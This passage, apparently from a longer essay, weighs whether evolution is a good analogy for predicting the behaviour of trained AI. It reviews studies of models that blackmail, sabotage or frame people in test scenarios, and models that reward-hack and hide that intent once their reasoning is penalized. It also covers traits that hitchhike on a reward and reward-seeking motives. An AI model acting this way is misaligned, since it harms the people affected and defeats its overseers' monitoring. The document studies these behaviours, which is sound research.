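The effects of training sometimes generalize in the direction developers want. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to make Anthropic's Claude models misbehave less often in three fictional situations, where a model with a goal to pursue had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and compared the results.

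| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | about 1% |
| A small set of conversations giving users ethical advice | about 1% |

The most striking success came from the advice conversations, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only advises. Although they look quite unlike the tests, they worked as well as a set of imitation tests 28 times as large. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate rose to 19 percent.

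In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well cut its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

In the same research, training directly on imitation tests lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the real tests but did not improve the model's results in separate audits covering a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but a low blackmail rate was no longer a good sign of how a model would behave elsewhere. In situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

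Kutasov and colleagues also tried many sets of training data and favoured those that lowered the test scores most, so some of the improvement may be specific to those tests. This is less of a concern for the advice conversations, because they also gave the best overall result in the wider audit. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward-hack if its training rewarded hacking, so their success is compatible with Google's result. It does count against a general expectation that training will disappoint its designers. The researchers were surprised too, because a small and indirect set of examples had worked so well.

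### Foreseen but not prevented

Specialists had less reason to be surprised by Google's result. In *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from early 2025, OpenAI researchers had already penalized a model's reasoning on purpose. They first showed that even a weaker model could detect another model's reward hacking by reading its reasoning, then built the monitor's verdict into the reward. A little of this training made models more capable and better behaved, but with more of it they kept hacking and hid their intentions. Google avoids penalizing what models write in their reasoning for the same reason. Its developers understood what such a penalty would do and let one through by mistake.

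Sims's towers were different because he seems not to have considered them until they appeared. Many cases fall between these two. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which their formula did not rule out. The physicists corrected the formula, then ended the collaboration when the next results broke another physical law. After the first failure they had good reason to expect more trouble, but not the particular form it took.

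Most people who train AI models today expect some reward hacking and look for it, but they can't list every shortcut in advance. Krakovna and colleagues warned in 2020 that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses, so a measure that has worked for years can fail when the optimizer improves. Yudkowsky's claim about failures of foresight therefore holds better for particular outcomes than for the general risk, which engineers now know well.

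The anecdotes also show little of the rationalizing that he attributed to the group selectionists. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and almost immediately got nearly perfect scores. He had expected the problem to be hard, so he grew suspicious and checked the simulator. The software was applying forces so large that the computer could not store the number and recorded zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. By contrast, the penalty in Google's run made hacking harder to notice, because it removed the evidence from the text that developers read to look for it.

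## Whether the lesson carries over from evolution to trained AI

The falling towers and silent shortcuts are evidence about artificial optimizers in their own right, and would count just as much if nobody had ever argued about red grouse. But Yudkowsky's fifth claim goes further. It holds that people misjudge AI for the same reason that the group selectionists misjudged evolution. That part is an argument by analogy:

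1. Evolution is an optimizer that works nothing like a mind.
2. Biologists predicted it wrongly because they consulted their own preferences.
3. The training of an AI also works nothing like a mind.
4. Predictions that a trained AI will turn out as people would like therefore deserve the same distrust.

The second step is weak as history, since Wynne-Edwards knew that animals eat their young and his mistake had mostly ordinary causes. The argument doesn't depend on his case, though, because a guess based only on the guesser's preferences is worthless if those preferences have no connection with what decides the outcome. That would be true even if no biologist had ever made such a guess, so the biology illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it.

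The claim that AI training has no connection to human preferences needs support, because developers spend much of their effort trying to put those preferences into training, which nobody did for natural selection. Most objections to the analogy are about how well developers succeed.

### Two lessons from evolution

Writers on AI also draw a second lesson from evolution, that selecting for one thing can produce creatures that want something else. Much of the published dispute is about this lesson. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and that their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce a similar mismatch between what it rewards and what the AI wants.

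The group selection story is about what an optimization process favours, whereas the sucralose story depends on what the products of that process want. Wade's beetle populations could stay small in unexpected ways without the beetles wanting anything. An objection to the sucralose lesson may therefore not apply to the group selection lesson.

Quintin Pope's *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (April 2023) disputes one analogy between human evolution and AI. Some people had argued that human abilities grew suddenly, by evolutionary standards, and that an AI's abilities might likewise outpace whatever kept it well behaved. Pope replied that the human case had a special cause. Evolution could change only genomes, and most of what a brain learned was lost at death until culture let people pass it on. AI training changes the network itself, and each round builds on the one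 before, so AI has no similar loss of learning to overcome.

This is a good reason not to infer the pace of AI progress from human history, but it has little bearing on whether people can guess which behaviour a training reward will favour.

### A more direct search

Pope's contrast between genomes and networks does suggest a difference that matters for both lessons. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, calculates which way to nudge each of the network's adjustable numbers to improve the score. Natural selection works with much less information. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares it to running a business in which the only feedback is whether the business goes bankrupt, so the owner makes millions of decisions without ever learning which ones mattered.

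The reply is that a more direct search is better at raising the score, whatever the score measures. If Krcah had used a faster method to breed creatures that jump, he might have got his kicking poles sooner. Directness would help only if it made the results easier to predict. Researchers have recently begun to test whether it does, using mathematics that comes partly from biology.

### Training as selection

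In reinforcement learning, one can treat a model's possible answers as a population whose make-up changes with each round of training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use this idea to derive the Price equation for language models:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω × Δs)

Here s is a score for how strongly an answer shows some trait, T is the average of s, and ω is the factor by which training changes an answer's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers follow a hint in the prompt. If one round of training makes each of those answers 10 percent more likely and every other answer 10 percent less likely, the covariance of s and ω is 0.05, so the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50 to 55 percent.

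Dividing both sides of the earlier equation for groups of altruists by w makes it match this one term for term. In the biological example, the second term contained the losses of altruists inside their groups. Here the second term is zero for traits that can be read directly from an answer, because an answer that follows a hint does so whichever version of the model wrote it. This experiment has no conflict between levels of selection, so the mathematics links AI training to selection in general and not to group selection.

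Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt also contained another person's suggestion, which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the condition. They ran each condition three times. When suggestions were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, changing a wrong suggestion had almost no effect on the trained model's answers. At 50 percent, one of the three runs produced a model that followed nearly every wrong suggestion, and at 75 and 90 percent, two of the three did. The same reward led to different results in different runs, as the same selection criterion had among Wade's low populations.

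They call this hitchhiking, meaning that a trait spreads although the reward doesn't target it. They compare it to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred for tameness from 1959, which within a few generations also had floppy ears and spotted coats. The comparison is a little generous to the model's designers, because someone who thought about the reward could have predicted the model's behavior. Following a suggestion that is right three times in four is a way to get correct answers, whereas floppy ears don't make a fox tame.

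In the experiment, the equation accounted for the measured changes almost exactly. It had to if the sampling was good, because ω comes from comparing the model before and after training. The equation would hold equally well if an engineer had changed the probabilities by hand. Soubki and colleagues say that it accounts for changes but doesn't predict them.

A forecast needs a rule for how reward changes the probabilities. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one, inspired by population genetics. In each batch of training, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to

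share of attempts that show it × their average advantage in score

A behaviour that appears in 1 percent of attempts with an advantage of 2 gains 0.02 units, while one that appears in 40 percent with an advantage of 0.1 gains 0.04. A common habit that helps slightly can therefore increase faster at first than a rare one that helps a lot. A gene with a 3 percent advantage, by contrast, grows by about 3 percent per generation relative to its rival, however rare it is, unless chance eliminates it. The Beam developers found that prevalence and advantage together predicted the effects of reinforcement learning better than prevalence alone.

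*Steepest Paths First* (2026) uses a relation that mirrors Russell Lande's equation for how traits respond to selection. It used measurements of a model taken before reinforcement learning to predict whether answers would at first grow longer or shorter, and was correct in all three settings tested. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so this is only preliminary evidence.

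Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, sets out a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as figuring out what earns reward.

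*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose training gives 1,000 rewards, spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn about 100 of them. If the same rewards are spread over 1,000 kinds, the trick can earn about one. Reasoning about what the grader will score highly could earn rewards on every task in both cases.

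Describing training as selection is therefore more than a metaphor, at least for reinforcement learning. This supports the third step of the analogy, since nothing in these equations resembles a person choosing what seems best. The situation is also less hopeless than the parable suggests, because these researchers have begun to do what Yudkowsky wanted, which was to calculate what an optimizer would do instead of asking what they would do in its place.

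Selection could become literal if AIs design their successors. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* lists copying, variation and selection as the requirements for evolution. A successful corporation can't reliably copy itself, but anyone can copy software exactly. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) applies the Price equation to such AIs. If no new variants appear, average fitness never falls, and it rises until only the fittest of the original designs remain. As with foxes, the fittest design is the one that spreads best, which may not be the one people would choose.

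### Developers choose what to teach

In *Against Most, But Not All, AI Risk Analogies* (January 2024), Matthew Barnett complained that people use analogies where they need evidence about AI itself. Comparing AIs to aliens, for example, leaves out that people train and test AIs to fill roles in human society. The same complaint applies to comparing AIs to wild foxes. An AI developer is more like Muir, who chose among cages of hens, checked the results every generation, and ended up with more peaceful hens.

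How much this control helps depends on whether developers can tell what they are teaching. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied the stage of training in which a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model. They report that removing the examples that show a bad trait is often a surprisingly poor way to prevent it.

Researchers examined three traits of a Gemini model: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. The date confusion and the blackmail came largely from the teacher that wrote the model's training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. The remaining examples evidently still carried something from the original teacher that the researchers couldn't identify.

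This weakens the claim that developers get what they choose, but it also gives them another way to instil traits they want. If a teacher model can pass on a bad trait through examples that look harmless, it can pass on a good one too. Engels and Nanda think transferring a behaviour is easier than filtering one out.

Testing has a similar weakness, because a developer who retrains a model until it passes a test has made passing that test part of what training selects for. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to pass the test he gave them. But training on Anthropic's ethical-advice conversations improved behaviour in situations quite unlike those conversations, so controlling the data can work. Developers have far more influence over a model than anyone had over the evolution of grouse, but they can't yet say in advance which of their efforts will carry over to situations outside training.

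### Learning from human writing

Language models are first trained to predict an enormous amount of human writing, whereas flour beetles learn nothing from people. Asking "What would a person do here?" may therefore work much better for predicting what a model will do than what a beetle will do. This is probably the most serious objection to the analogy, because someone who raises it can accept the third step and still reject the conclusion. Even if training is nothing like a mind, the model it produces could be enough like one for human expectations to be useful.

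Some of the recent results fit this view. A student who gets suggestions that are usually right may stop doing the sums, and a child punished for admitting to something may stop admitting to it. Expectations like these would have predicted the hint-following models and the silent shortcuts fairly well, but they would not have helped anyone predict Sims's towers, which had learned nothing from people.

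Yudkowsky (2026) replies in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* that the part of a current AI that talks to users, and apologizes when it has disobeyed them, doesn't seem to be in charge of the part that writes code or prose. He compares the talking part to Friedrich-Werner von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow, who worked for good relations until hours before Germany invaded in June 1941. Schulenburg was probably sincere, but he didn't run Germany. On this view, a model's humanlike conversation is poor evidence of what it will do when it has a task to finish.

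Yudkowsky formed this impression by using two models from the summer of 2026, and an impression is weaker evidence than an experiment. The ambassador is also an odd example, because the government that ignored him was made up of people. Anyone he misled had trusted the wrong people rather than failed to imagine a nonhuman process. Still, Google's result makes the general worry reasonable, since the model increasingly took shortcuts without mentioning them.

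Language models might behave badly even if human expectations predict them well. People write about blackmail, flattery and fraud as well as kindness, and a model that closely resembled its training text could reproduce any of these, though it would surprise us less than the beetles did. The objection therefore counts more against the claim that people can't foresee what AI will do than against the claim that AI could do harm.

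### Distrust of nature and of intelligence

Carlsmith treats the beetle story as part of a larger outlook he calls deep atheism. Deep atheists, like ordinary atheists, deny that a good God made the world, but they also withdraw trust from other things people rely on, such as nature, parents, traditions and institutions. In Carlsmith's reading of Yudkowsky, this distrust extends to intelligence.

Yudkowsky reasons that if a perfect God had made everything, one could expect whatever exists to be good at bottom, even when it looked terrible. Without such a God, the fact that something exists is no reason to think it is good. Most ways of arranging things do not turn out well, so anyone who expects a good result needs evidence. He thinks many people rely on wishful thinking instead.

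People who distrust intelligence as a way to make an AI good argue that it helps a mind get what it wants but can't determine what it wants. An AI could therefore understand human morality thoroughly and not care about it. Some philosophers disagree, because they think there are moral truths that any sufficiently good reasoner would discover. A reader named Roko suggested something similar in the comments on *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, and Yudkowsky rejected it. Carlsmith observes that few such philosophers would rely on reason alone to make an AI good. They usually add that the AI must also be motivated by the truths it discovers, which leaves developers with much the same problem of getting it to care about morality.

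He doesn't accept the whole outlook. He distinguishes being open to the possibility that the truth is terrible from making particular claims about how far to trust a parent, a government or a natural process. Those claims depend on evidence, which might support trust. He thinks Yudkowsky sometimes treats disagreement about the evidence as a lack of courage.

Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, replies with what he calls optimistic cosmism. On this view, the universe may be indifferent, but small creatures can understand their surroundings and build safe places within them, using things like immune systems and courts. He says the prospect of superintelligent AI is testing his optimism. He also doubts that deep atheism is yet a scientific claim, because nobody has defined a "friendly" or "hostile" universe precisely enough to test the claim.

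That difficulty affects the beetles too. Someone who already distrusts nature will remember the cannibals and the parasitic wasps, and someone who trusts it can point to moth larvae that evolved to eat fewer of their neighbours, but neither set of examples shows how an AI will behave.

### Pessimism or only uncertainty

Even if the analogy works perfectly and hopeful guesses about AI have no predictive value, it doesn't follow that AI will turn out badly. Carlsmith says that before looking at the evidence, one should expect a thing to be "blank", neither good nor bad, because being bad is also a particular way to be.

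He adds that indifference can also be bad, and that the starting odds of a good outcome depend on what a person values. A shaken box of sand will almost certainly disappoint someone who will accept only a sandcastle, and almost certainly please someone who will accept anything except one. We can't tell from the group selection story which of these cases a good future resembles.

Yudkowsky needs further premises to get from uncertainty to pessimism. He thinks human values are demanding, so a future shaped by almost any other goal would contain little of worth. In his reply to Roko, he also argued that an AI that wanted only paperclips and one that wanted only cheesecake would both try to survive and to take all the resources in the universe, and each would prefer the other dead. An AI indifferent to people could therefore be dangerous to them without malice.

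These are serious arguments, but they don't rely on Wynne-Edwards or Wade. They also depend on what training produces. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* examines AIs whose motives are whatever training favours most, and calls it "far from certain" that such AIs will arise. One reason is that telling a model during training that a shortcut is acceptable may let better motives do equally well. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the reward-seeking result from OpenAI's o3 on an open model, Olmo 3, and didn't find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the original, but it is a reason not to assume that every training run will have the same result.

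Pessimistic guesses can also come from taste, and Yudkowsky's guess of cannibalism was wrong about the low lines on average. Applying his rule fairly means asking whether each prediction, frightening or hopeful, came from studying the process or from the predictor's sense of how such stories end.

People may still have good reason to prepare for the worst. A commenter on *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, JamesAndrix, suggested assuming that an opponent will always make the best possible move, so that any mistake it makes will be to one's advantage. A person can plan this way without believing that the opponent is perfect, just as engineers build bridges to hold heavier loads than they expect.

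How much to prepare is a separate question. Carlsmith relays an objection from the writer Kaj Sotala that vigilance takes resources, and the mere possibility of danger doesn't justify spending them. An engineer can choose a safety margin because other engineers have measured how strong steel is and how heavy trucks are. For AI, the corresponding measurements include how often a behaviour appears before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favours it.
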